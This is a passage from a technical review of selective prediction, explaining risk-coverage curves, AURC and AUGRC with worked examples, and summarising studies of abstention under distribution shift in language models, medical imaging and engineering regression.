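Saeed and colleagues ran 27 tests on shifted data for each model, with a target error rate of 10%. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, the error rate exceeded the target in 15 tests when the score was the highest probability and in 5 when it was their learned score, although the two scores ranked errors almost equally well. The researchers suggest that one threshold on the highest probability does not work for both tasks with 4 options and tasks with 77. A score can therefore rank inputs well within each dataset but still work poorly with a single threshold across several.

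They state that no guarantee is possible for a shift the system has not seen. To renew the guarantee, the developer needs a labelled sample from the new conditions, and later inputs must be exchangeable with that sample. The score and the candidate thresholds must also come from separate data so the final test is unbiased.

A system has to detect the shift before it can do any of this. When only class frequencies changed, methods that monitored confidence or the network's internal features detected at most 1% of the shifts. A test that compared the frequencies of predicted labels with their usual values detected 95% to 99%, after about 36 inputs. After an alarm, the system switches to a stricter threshold until new labels arrive. On exam questions from many subjects, this reduced the share of simulated streams with too many errors from 98% to 44% for Qwen3-0.6B, but only from 100% to 84%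 for the larger Qwen3-4B.

For each new kind of data, Saeed and colleagues used 300 labelled items to retrain the model and another 80 to decide whether to keep the update. They then used 160 more to set a new threshold. The table shows the results with a target error rate of 10%.

| Data | Qwen3-0.6B: coverage | Qwen3-0.6B: error rate | Qwen3-4B: coverage | Qwen3-4B: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
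| Original tasks | 64.5% | 11.6% | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Customer requests, half outside the listed topics | 44.5% | 4.5% | 67.0% | 3.5% |
| Banking questions, 77 options | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Financial news, 20 options | 1.2% | 40.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |

Renewal worked well for the customer requests, where both models had abstained every time under the thresholds from the original tasks. On the banking questions, the models still abstained every time. The error rates for financial news are high but based on very few answers. The smaller model gave 5 answers, 2 of them wrong, and the larger one gave 22, 6 of them wrong.

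Saeed and colleagues call certification on 160 items fragile. At the 90% confidence they used, showing that the error rate is below 10% requires at least 22 accepted items with no errors, and showing that it is below 5% requires at least 45. If the model is confident on only a few of the 160 items, no threshold can pass certification.

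## Measuring abstention with risk-coverage curves

Each threshold gives a system one coverage and one selective risk. Researchers comparing two uncertainty scores usually want to see how they perform at every threshold, so they plot selective risk against coverage for each score, which gives a risk-coverage curve.

### Drawing the curve

The curve requires a labelled test set and an uncertainty score for each input:

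1. Sort the inputs from least to most uncertain.
2. Answer only the first input, then the first two, and so on until the system answers them all.
3. At each step, plot the share of inputs answered (coverage) against the error rate among them (selective risk).

Only the order of the scores matters, not their size.

Suppose a classifier gets nine of ten inputs right. The error ranks as the most certain answer under one uncertainty score and the fifth most certain under another.

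| Inputs answered | Coverage | Selective risk, error ranked first | Selective risk, error ranked fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 60% | 17% | 17% |
| 7 | 70% | 14% | 14% |
| 8 | 80% | 13% | 13% |
| 9 | 90% | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Both curves end at 10%, the classifier's error rate without abstention. The first starts at 100% because the classifier's only answer at that point is wrong, then falls as the classifier adds correct answers. With a good score, the curve stays near zero at low coverage and rises only near full coverage.

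*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve for a network tested on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, with the softmax probability as the confidence score. The network got about 29% of the images wrong when it answered all of them, and about 6% of its answers wrong when it answered only the half it was most confident about. Some papers, such as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), plot accuracy instead of risk, which flips the curve vertically.

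### AURC, excess AURC and coverage at a fixed risk

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. If $R_k$ is the selective risk when the system answers the $k$ least uncertain of $n$ inputs, then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

For the ten inputs, the AURC is 0.293 when the error ranks first and 0.085 when it ranks fifth. Lower is better. A random ordering has the same expected error rate at every coverage, so its expected AURC is the classifier's overall error rate.

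Even a perfect ordering, which ranks every error last, has an AURC above zero, because at high coverage the system must answer inputs it gets wrong. For the CIFAR-100 network, this minimum was about 0.048. Geifman and colleagues subtract the minimum from the AURC to get the excess AURC, which measures how far an ordering is from perfect. In the ten-input example, the minimum is 0.01, so the excess is 0.283 for the first score and 0.075 for the second.

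The excess area under the risk-coverage curve was introduced to make results from different problems comparable, but it still depends on the classifier's accuracy. Ordering inputs at random gives an excess of about 0.05 when the error rate is 5%, and about 0.24 when it is 29%.

Coverage at a fixed risk, as in the CVP results, is the largest share of inputs a system can answer without exceeding a target error rate. With a target of 5%, a system using the score that ranks the error first can't answer any inputs, while one using the score that ranks it fifth can answer 40% of them.

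This measure is easy to explain to a user, but it can depend on very few inputs. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trained two networks to label 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal, then compared the better network with the average of the two. Accuracy was similar, at 96.6% for the single network and 97.3% for the average. But the single network could answer only 18.3% of the images before its first error, compared with 72.8% for the average. Each of these coverage figures depends only on the rank of one image, the most confident error.

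The averaged network also had the lower AURC in all five rounds of testing, which is better evidence that it ranks errors well. Yet it missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single network. AURC counts a missed abnormal cell the same as a false alarm, although in screening a miss is usually worse.

### Generalized risk and AUGRC

Generalized risk is the number of wrong answers as a share of all inputs, which equals selective risk times coverage. Conformal risk control limits this same quantity. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue for averaging generalized risk rather than selective risk, and call the result AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve.

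The two areas weight errors differently. An error at rank $t$ affects the curve at every step from $t$ to $n$. At step $k$, it adds $1/k$ to the selective risk but only $1/n$ to the generalized risk. Averaged over all steps, its contributions are

$$\text{AURC: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{AUGRC: } \frac{n-t+1}{n^2}$$

For ten inputs, one error adds the following amounts.

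| Rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 10 (least confident) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Moving the error from fifth to first multiplies its contribution to AURC by 3.5 and its contribution to AUGRC by 1.7. The difference grows with the size of the test set. With 10,000 inputs, an error ranked first adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

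AUGRC also has a simple formula. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy and $A_f$ the failure-detection AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Then

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A_f)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term is the penalty for ranking errors ahead of correct answers, and the second is what remains when the ordering is perfect. Raising accuracy or $A_f$ while holding the other fixed always lowers AUGRC. A random ordering has $A_f = 1/2$, so its AUGRC is half the error rate.

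In the ten-input example, $a$ is 0.9. If the error ranks fifth, four of the nine correct answers have lower uncertainty, so $A_f$ is 4/9 and the formula gives 0.055. The table has 0.06 because it averages the generalized risk at the end of each step, while the formula corresponds to joining the points with straight lines. For the same reason, an error at rank one gives 0.10 in the table and 0.095 with the formula. Kuboyama (2026) points out in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* that the choice of convention can change which of two classifiers has the lower area. When several inputs have the same score, Kuboyama averages over all their possible orders so that the result does not depend on how the software sorts them.

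### Where AURC gives odd results

Traub and colleagues use 20 predictions to show that AURC can improve even when both accuracy and the ranking of errors get worse. Ten predictions are enough to produce the same effect.

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Failure-detection AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
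| 4, 5 and 7 | 70% | 0.48 | 0.242 | 0.17 |

The first two systems have the same accuracy and failure-detection AUROC, and therefore the same AUGRC, but the first has twice the AURC of the second. The third system is less accurate than the first and slightly worse at ranking its errors, but its AURC is lower because its most confident predictions are all correct.

A similar reversal occurred with real networks on CIFAR-10. Traub and colleagues compared a network that has an extra output for abstaining with one that uses the entropy of its predictions under dropout. The network with the extra output was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but it had the worse AURC. Just four of its 446 errors on the test set caused the largest peaks in its selective risk.

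With 446 errors among 10,000 images, a perfect ordering has an AURC of about 0.001. Moving one of those errors to the top rank roughly doubles the AURC.

Both networks made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC can therefore heavily penalize a network for confidently disagreeing with a wrong label.

The choice of measure often affects which method looks best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

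### The case for selective risk

Someone who receives an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is the selective risk. Generalized risk can be low simply because the system rarely answers. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as the right measure at a fixed threshold, for instance when telling a patient how reliable an accepted diagnosis is, but they object to averaging it over thresholds.

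In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) train language models to reduce AURC directly. They consider its extra weight on confident errors sensible because a confident answer is likely to be accepted even as the threshold gets stricter, so an error there affects more of the possible systems. AUGRC also counts an error at every threshold that accepts it, but does not give the error more weight when fewer other answers are accepted.

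AUGRC depends mostly on performance at high coverage. If inputs are ranked at random, three quarters of AUGRC comes from coverage above 50%, compared with half of AURC. AUGRC is therefore poorly suited to a system that will answer only its most confident 20% of inputs. AURC is more sensitive to errors in that range, but also noisier there. If the intended coverage is known, the selective risk at that coverage is more informative than either area. Traub and colleagues also suggest computing AUGRC over only the relevant range.

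The two areas often agree. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to identify malignant nodules and compared three uncertainty scores. One was based on the maximum softmax probability, and the other two, predictive variance and mutual information, measured disagreement among the networks.

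| Score | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Predictive variance | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Softmax ranks first and variance second by both area measures. The variance came from separately trained networks, not from propagation, but this is another case where softmax is hard to outperform.

AURC is still common in papers from 2026, often alongside a measure at a fixed point. Wieczorek and colleagues add coverage at a target risk in their tests of CVP, and Jürgens and colleagues add the same measure. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning, adds selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses AURC to summarize performance across thresholds. Kuboyama uses AUGRC, and Sadib and colleagues report both AURC and AUGRC.

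### Test sets with unfamiliar inputs

If a digit classifier's test set also contains letters, every answer to a letter is an error. The areas under the risk-coverage curves then depend on the share of letters as well as on the quality of the uncertainty score.

Let $\pi$ be the share of unfamiliar inputs, and suppose the classifier makes no mistakes on familiar ones. The best possible score ranks all the familiar inputs first, so the system makes no errors up to a coverage of $1-\pi$. At a higher coverage $c$, it has run out of familiar inputs, and its wrong answers make up $c-(1-\pi)$ of the test set. That is its generalized risk. Dividing by $c$ gives its selective risk, $1-(1-\pi)/c$. The best possible areas are therefore

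$$\text{AURC}^* = \int_{1-\pi}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-\pi}{c}\right)dc = \pi + (1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)$$

$$\text{AUGRC}^* = \int_{1-\pi}^{1}\big(c-(1-\pi)\big)\,dc = \frac{\pi^2}{2}$$

With a random ordering, the selective risk is $\pi$ at every coverage, so AURC is $\pi$ and AUGRC is $\pi/2$.

| Unfamiliar share $\pi$ | Best AURC | Random AURC | Best AUGRC | Random AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
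| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

A perfect uncertainty score has a worse AURC on a test set where half the inputs are unfamiliar than a random score has on one where 10% are. Half the inputs in Petersen and colleagues' set of digits and letters are unfamiliar, so no uncertainty score can bring AURC on it below 0.153.

If the classifier also makes mistakes on familiar inputs, the same formulas apply with $\pi$ replaced by the overall error rate. Geifman and colleagues derived the AURC formula in that form. With a 5% error rate on the familiar half, for example, the overall error rate is 52.5% and the best possible AURC rises to 0.171.

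The areas also change with $\pi$ for an imperfect score, even if it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs equally well in both test sets. For example, if an unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty than a familiar one 90% of the time, Traub and colleagues' formula gives an AUGRC of 0.014 for $\pi = 0.1$ and 0.15 for $\pi = 0.5$.

Their benchmark results have a similar spread. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the softmax score had an AUGRC of 0.005 on familiar images alone, 0.166 when the test set also included CIFAR-100 images, and 0.291 when it included photographs of house numbers instead. The higher AUGRC with house numbers does not mean that they are harder to detect, because AUGRC also depends on the share of unfamiliar images in the test set. The public test set of house numbers has about 26,000 images, while the two CIFAR test sets have 10,000 each. If the benchmark used all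 of them, the unfamiliar share was 50% with CIFAR-100 and 72% with house numbers. The best possible AUGRC would then be at least 0.125 with CIFAR-100 and 0.261 with house numbers, which accounts for most of the difference between the two results.

Subtracting the best possible area does not fully solve the problem, because the range between the best and random areas also depends on $\pi$. For AURC, this range is 0.095 at $\pi = 0.1$ and 0.347 at $\pi = 0.5$. Areas are therefore comparable only between methods tested with the same share of unfamiliar inputs. To compare results across different shares, researchers can use the AUROC between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which does not depend on their proportions, or weight the inputs to give every test set the same share.

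The share of letters also affects the error rate in deployment. With the earlier threshold, which accepts 95% of digits and 10% of letters, wrong answers on letters make up almost 10% of all answers when half of the inputs are letters, but only 0.1% when 1% are. A curve from a half-and-half test set can show which score separates letters from digits better, but it does not predict the error rate of a system that rarely receives letters.

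### Few inputs at low coverage

The left end of a risk-coverage curve is estimated from very few inputs. At 1% coverage of a 1,000-image test set, the selective risk is computed from ten images, and one more error raises it by ten percentage points. AURC gives this estimate the same weight as the one at full coverage, which is computed from all 1,000 images. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) warns that part of the curve may be missing as coverage approaches zero.

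Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, using the model's stated confidence to decide when to abstain. The strictest threshold in the main results had a selective risk of 1.9% at 17.3% coverage, or one error in 52 answers. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate, which is used for choosing thresholds, was 8.8%. Ortiz left out any point with fewer than 50 answers because the estimates are too noisy.

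The model's confidence also took only a few values, such as 0.7 and 0.9, so many questions were tied. Raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.92 cut the number of answers from 189 to 52. Part of the curve can therefore come from the software drawing lines between points rather than from thresholds a developer could use.

Pooling predictions from several networks can also distort the curve. Albzour and Lam trained a new network for each of five parts of their data, and the AURC of a single network averaged 0.0045 across the parts. It rose to 0.0072 when they pooled all the predictions and sorted them together. Each network had its own calibration, so a confidence of 0.9 from one did not mean the same as 0.9 from another. Sadib and colleagues avoided this by converting the scores to percentile ranks within each part before pooling them.

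### When the average hides the threshold in use

A system with a lower AURC can still have a higher error rate at the threshold it will use. In the ten-prediction example, the system with errors at ranks 4, 5 and 7 has a lower AURC than the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10, but its selective risk is lower only at coverage of 30% or less. The two are equal at 40%, and the first is worse at every higher coverage. At 80%, its selective risk is 37.5%, compared with 12.5% for the other.

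AUGRC can mislead in the same way, because in any average a gain at one coverage can offset a loss at another. In the same example, the system with errors at ranks 1 and 10 has the better AUGRC, but it would be the wrong choice for a developer who plans to answer only the most confident 30%.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) gives a possible example from eye disease. Networks graded photographs of the retina, and risk was the share of answered images with serious disease that the network labelled as not needing treatment. With a dropout network, a score designed to detect confusion between serious and mild grades had the lowest area, 0.197, compared with 0.249 for entropy. But at 80% coverage, entropy had the lower risk, 29.4% against 31.6%. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.5 percentage points, so the reversal could be chance, but the score's large advantage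 in area clearly did not carry over to 80% coverage.

Sadib and colleagues also tested a complete procedure, in which the system either recommended for or against a biopsy or sent the image to a radiologist. Softmax had the best areas under the curve, but it sent 32.3% of images for review, compared with 30.0% for predictive variance. It also wrongly advised against a biopsy for fewer malignant nodules (0.14% compared with 0.22%). These differences are small relative to their uncertainty, and the better score would depend on the harm of a missed cancer relative to the burden of a review.

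*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a strong AUROC does not ensure reliable abstention at strict error targets. In tests of the language model Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate to 15% or below unless the model abstained on almost every question. Some wrong answers had very low entropy, so tightening the threshold did not remove them.

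For this reason, they report a second measure alongside excess AURC. For each target error rate between 5% and 30%, they choose a threshold on one set of data and measure the error rate on another. The target calibration error is the average gap between the target and measured error rates. Unlike the area measures, it tests whether a threshold chosen in advance achieves the developer's target.

### Regression

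In regression, answers are rarely exactly right, so the curve uses the size of the error. The procedure is otherwise the same. We sort the inputs by predicted variance, accept them one at a time, and plot the average loss, usually squared error, among those accepted. Geifman and colleagues' definition of selective risk allows any loss.

Suppose a network estimates the volume of four hearts. In order of increasing predicted variance, its errors are 1, 4, 2 and 10 milliliters.

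| Scans answered | Squared error of the newest scan | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 16 | 8.5 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 100 | 30.25 | 30.25 |

The AURC is 11.7, the average of the selective risks, and the AUGRC is 10, the average of the generalized risks. A perfect ordering would swap the second and third scans and lower the AURC to 10.2, so the excess AURC is 1.5. The perfect ordering's curve is above zero even at the lowest coverage because every estimate has some error.

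These areas are in squared milliliters, so they can't be compared with areas for other quantities, and the formulas based on $\pi$ and accuracy no longer apply. A few very large errors can dominate the areas. Traub and colleagues expect this to make AURC even more sensitive to confident errors, since a single one can be arbitrarily large. If only errors above a certain size matter, a developer can count an estimate as wrong when it is off by more than, say, 5 milliliters, and then use the same curves and formulas as for classification.

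## Test results on shifted and out-of-distribution data

Petersen and colleagues tested whether SDP helps a digit classifier abstain on letters, and its pairwise scores did somewhat better than the softmax baseline. The test used propagated variance, but only with a small network and simple images. Larger tests on medical images and engineering measurements use more realistic shifts, but they get their variances from sampling, a network's own output, or ensembles of separately trained networks.

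### Digits and letters

Petersen and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers with ReLUs and a final layer that computes ten logits. They tested it on 10,000 other MNIST digits mixed with 10,000 handwritten letters from EMNIST, which uses the same format. They report the area under the risk-coverage curve, averaged over ten runs.

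For a network with ordinary softmax training, they compared five uncertainty scores:

- Softmax entropy measures how widely the softmax probabilities are spread over the ten digits.
- Orthonormal certificates are functions of the network's internal features that return values near zero on the training data. Larger values suggest an unfamiliar input.
- Dirichlet outputs turn the propagated means and variances into a distribution over possible class probabilities.
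- The Gaussian pairwise score uses the probability that one class beats another under Gaussian noise.
- The Cauchy pairwise score does the same with Cauchy noise.

The Dirichlet and pairwise scores use SDP with a noise level of 0.1 in every pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The researchers also trained networks with propagation, using either SDP with the pairwise loss or diagonal moment matching with Dirichlet outputs.

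| Training | Uncertainty score | Area (lower is better) | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax entropy | 21.4% | 0.6 |
| Ordinary | Orthonormal certificates | 24.2% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary | Dirichlet outputs | 32.0% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary | Gaussian pairwise | 20.4% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary | Cauchy pairwise | 19.2% | 1.0 |
| Moment matching | Best score tried | 19.0% | 1.0 |
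| SDP | Softmax entropy | 20.6% | 0.4 |
| SDP | Gaussian pairwise | 19.0% | 0.3 |
| SDP | Cauchy pairwise | 18.3% | 0.3 |

SDP does not change a trained network's predictions, so all scores for the ordinary network rank the same answers, including the same errors. The 2.2-point difference between softmax entropy and the Cauchy score therefore comes entirely from better ranking. With ten runs, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

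Training with SDP helped less than changing the score. It lowered the area by 0.8 points with softmax entropy and 0.9 points with the Cauchy score. On the SDP-trained network, switching from softmax entropy to the Cauchy score lowered the area by another 2.3 points.

Moment matching came close to SDP, at 19.0% against 18.3%. The difference is smaller than the spread between the moment-matching runs, so it is weak evidence that SDP is better. The moment-matching version discards covariances, which makes it much faster on large networks.

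The certificates may have failed because digits and letters have similar internal features. The Dirichlet outputs did worst on the ordinary network, but Petersen and colleagues point out that these outputs were designed for networks trained with moment matching.

### How close the scores are to perfect

The paper gives 12.5% as the area for a perfect system, which answers every digit correctly and ranks all the letters last. This does not match how the paper describes the curve, as the error among the most certain predictions at each coverage, which is selective risk. With equal numbers of digits and letters, the best possible area is 15.3% for selective risk and 12.5% for generalized risk, which divides the number of errors by the total number of inputs.

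One possible explanation is that the calculation used a straight line instead of the actual risk curve. A perfect system makes no errors up to 50% coverage, and half of its answers are wrong at 100% coverage. The area under a straight line between these two points is 12.5%. But selective risk rises along a curve above that line. At 75% coverage, for example, the system has answered all the digits and half of the letters, so a third of its answers are wrong, while the line gives a quarter.

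The size of the improvement depends on which risk the reported areas measure. The table shows how many percentage points each score is from the best possible area.

| | If the areas use selective risk | If they use generalized risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible area | 15.3% | 12.5% |
| Area for a random order | 50% | 25% |
| Softmax entropy, ordinary training | 6.1 above best | 8.9 above best |
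| Cauchy pairwise, ordinary training | 3.9 above best | 6.7 above best |
| Cauchy pairwise, SDP training | 3.0 above best | 5.8 above best |

Compared with softmax entropy on an ordinary network, SDP training with the Cauchy score removes about half of the avoidable area under selective risk, but only about a third under generalized risk. The Dirichlet result depends even more on the choice of risk. Its area of 32.0% is well below the 50% for a random order under selective risk, but worse than the 25% under generalized risk.

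The areas seem more likely to use selective risk than generalized risk. The text describes selective risk, and if the areas used generalized risk, the formula for AUGRC would imply that softmax entropy ranked a random letter as less certain than a random digit only 64% of the time. That would be surprisingly low, since Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax score reached 85% for printed letters and 96% for handwritten characters from other alphabets, although they used a different network and different images.

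A simple model helps to interpret the areas. Suppose that a share $q$ of the letters are mixed evenly among the digits in the ranking, and the rest come after every digit. If the network makes no errors on digits, the area under the selective risk curve is

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{1+q}{2}\right)$$

In this model, an area of 21.4% corresponds to $q = 13\%$ and an area of 18.3% to $q = 6\%$, so the best SDP system roughly halves the share of letters that pass for digits. These percentages are rough because real scores do not divide letters so neatly.

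### What digits and letters can show

The letters have the same size and format as the digits, so a score can only distinguish them by shape, not by background or brightness. This makes the test harder than telling digits from random noise or photographs.

Some handwritten letters are also nearly impossible to tell from digits, such as O from 0 and I from 1. If all 26 letters are equally common, about 4% of them are O's. If a score confused only the O's with digits and ranked every other letter last, the model above would give an area of 17.2%. If the reported areas measure selective risk, the best result of 18.3% may therefore be close to the practical limit for this test.

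That success may not carry over to other unfamiliar inputs. Letters made of digit-like strokes may often fall near a boundary between classes, where the pairwise scores show high uncertainty, but a photograph of an unknown object may not. The images are also small and greyscale, and the network has far fewer layers than networks used for photographs or medical scans.

Petersen and colleagues did not include an ensemble, dropout or any other method with weight uncertainty in this comparison. They also did not set a threshold on digits alone, as a developer would have to, and count the letters that passed it. The area shows that the ranking improved on average over all thresholds, but not how many letters a particular system would answer.

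### Images under graded shift

A digit classifier should refuse every letter, but many shifted inputs still have a correct label that the network could give, such as "dog" for a blurred photograph of a dog. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), Rabanser and Papernot tested whether abstention can separate the shifted images a network gets right from those it gets wrong.

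They compared each system with a perfect ordering of its own predictions. If the network gets a share $a$ of all inputs right, the selective classification gap at coverage $c$ is the accuracy of the perfect ordering minus the system's actual accuracy on the inputs it answers:

$$\Delta(c) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - \text{acc}(c)$$

The average of this gap over all levels of coverage is the excess AURC.

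Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on CIFAR-10C, which adds artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. They also used Camelyon17, where a network detects cancer in tissue images from a hospital system that supplied none of the training data, and a simple two-dimensional dataset that they sheared, rotated and shifted. As the shifts grew stronger, accuracy on the answered inputs fell further below what a perfect ordering would give. They conclude that abstention no longer isolated the easy inputs and that the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". They recommend combining abstention with a score that ranks inputs more robustly or with a separate check for distribution shift.

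Suppose a network classifies 95% of clean images and 70% of corrupted ones correctly. More than half of its predictions are correct in both cases, so a system that answers only half of the images could in principle avoid every error. A better ranking of the images would therefore have avoided any error the system makes at 50% coverage.

However, the gap also depends on the network's accuracy, so the result does not prove that the scores became worse at ranking. If the predictions were ranked at random, the expected gap at 50% coverage would be 5 points for the clean images and 30 for the corrupted ones, even though the ranking would be equally useless for both. An AUROC for distinguishing correct from wrong predictions would separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of worse ranking. Either way, more of the answers are wrong, and abstention does not remove enough of them.

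In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 abstention methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. They found that none was clearly best overall and that the best choice depended on what the user wanted. Their comparison predates CVP, which Wieczorek and colleagues tested only on in-distribution data.

### Abstaining by variance in image regression

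In 2023, Gustafsson and colleagues tested variance-based abstention on 12 image regression datasets. Their networks estimated quantities such as the volume of a heart chamber or the number of pixels covered by a tumor, and gave a 90% prediction interval for each image. The researchers adjusted these intervals until exactly 90% of them contained the true value on held-out images without the shift. They set the abstention threshold on the same images so that the system would answer 95% of them.

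The variance in their main test is an output of the network, trained to match the size of the network's errors. For comparison, they fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the network's internal features on the training images, and the system refused images whose features had a low density under that mixture. The table gives the share of images each system answered and its interval coverage, which is the share of answered images whose interval contained the true value. The target coverage is 90%.

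| Test | No abstention: interval coverage | Variance: answered | Variance: interval coverage | Density: answered | Density: interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells, no shift | 90.3% | 95.7% | 90.5% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Number of cells, gap in training range | 66.0% | 97.5% | 65.3% | 49.4% | 89.1% |
| Heart volume | 73.1% | 69.2% | 74.8% | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| Area of skin lesions | 79.7% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 82.2% |
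| Area of cell nuclei | 58.9% | 99.9% | 58.9% | 90.6% | 59.6% |
| Area of buildings | 69.9% | 70.8% | 72.6% | 65.2% | 76.5% |

The variance clearly failed in the second row. The training images contained fewer than 50 cells or more than 150, while the test images contained from 1 to 200. About half of the test range was therefore new, but with the variance the system still answered 97.5% of the images. With the density score, the system answered about half of them and kept its intervals close to the 90% target.

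The density score was much less successful on real images. For heart volume, the networks trained on images taken at the end of a contraction, when the chamber is small, and had to estimate the larger volume just before a contraction. Selection by either score rejected about 30% of these images, but interval coverage rose by only about 2 percentage points. For cell nuclei, the test images came from a different institution that preserved and stained tissue differently. Selection by variance accepted almost all of them, although more than 40% of the intervals missed the true value.

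Gustafsson and colleagues averaged an ensemble of five networks and abstained when the networks' predictions disagreed, but this did not solve the problem. On synthetic images of chairs with a gap in the range of training angles, interval coverage rose from 73.1% to 79.5%, with abstention on 22.9% of images. On the heart volume task, interval coverage fell from 79.6% to 76.3%, with abstention on 31% of images.

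That drop may not mean that the ensemble refused the wrong images. Disagreement between the networks also widens their interval, which makes it more likely to contain the true value. Refusing the images with the most disagreement removes many of the widest intervals, so interval coverage can fall even if the remaining errors are smaller. The study did not report the size of the errors on the images each system answered.

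### Engineering data with three degrees of shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven public datasets, testing each method with no shift, a soft shift and a hard shift. Under the hard shift, the methods had to make predictions for conditions that were rare or absent in the training data.

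| Quantity to predict | Training data | Hard-shift test data |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Up to 28 days old | More than 28 days old |
| Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Resistance of a yacht hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Wear of a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
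| Remaining life of a jet engine | One type of fault | An additional type of fault |
| Carbon monoxide, from a cheap sensor | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

Under the soft shift, the training and test data cover the same range but in different proportions. For every dataset except the engines, a measurement enters the training pool with probability

$$P(\text{training pool}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.5z}}$$

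where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the shift variable, such as temperature or speed, exceeds its average. A measurement one standard deviation below the average has an 82% chance of entering the pool, and one that far above the average has an 18% chance. The rest become test data. For the engines, the training pool instead includes 20% of those from the group with the additional fault.

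The researchers tuned every method using only training data and repeated each test five times. The table gives the average interval coverage over the seven datasets, with a target of 95%. The last column gives the average interval width under the hard shift, as a share of the quantity's full range.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 29% |
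| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |

Interval coverage fell from 96% to 54% for the Bayesian network and from 96% to 60% for the deep ensemble. Under the hard shift, none of the 11 methods that always gave an interval averaged close to 95% coverage. Lawal and colleagues also found no consistent difference in how the methods ranked on a measure that rewards both narrow and accurate intervals, but with only seven datasets, their statistical test could have missed a real difference.

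The Gaussian process methods had the highest coverage partly because their intervals were so wide. A Gaussian process predicts by comparing an input with the training examples, and its variance grows as the input gets further from them. How quickly it grows depends on a function called the kernel. With the default kernel, the Gaussian process covered every hard-shift value for the ship's turbine, but its average interval was twice as wide as the full range of the data, which is too wide to be useful.

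Errors grew much faster than the intervals. The typical error of each method was 4% to 6% of the full range without a shift and 18% to 39% under the hard shift. On the yacht data, the hard shift made the median method's error 70 times as large. Across methods and datasets, interval coverage usually fell most where errors grew most.

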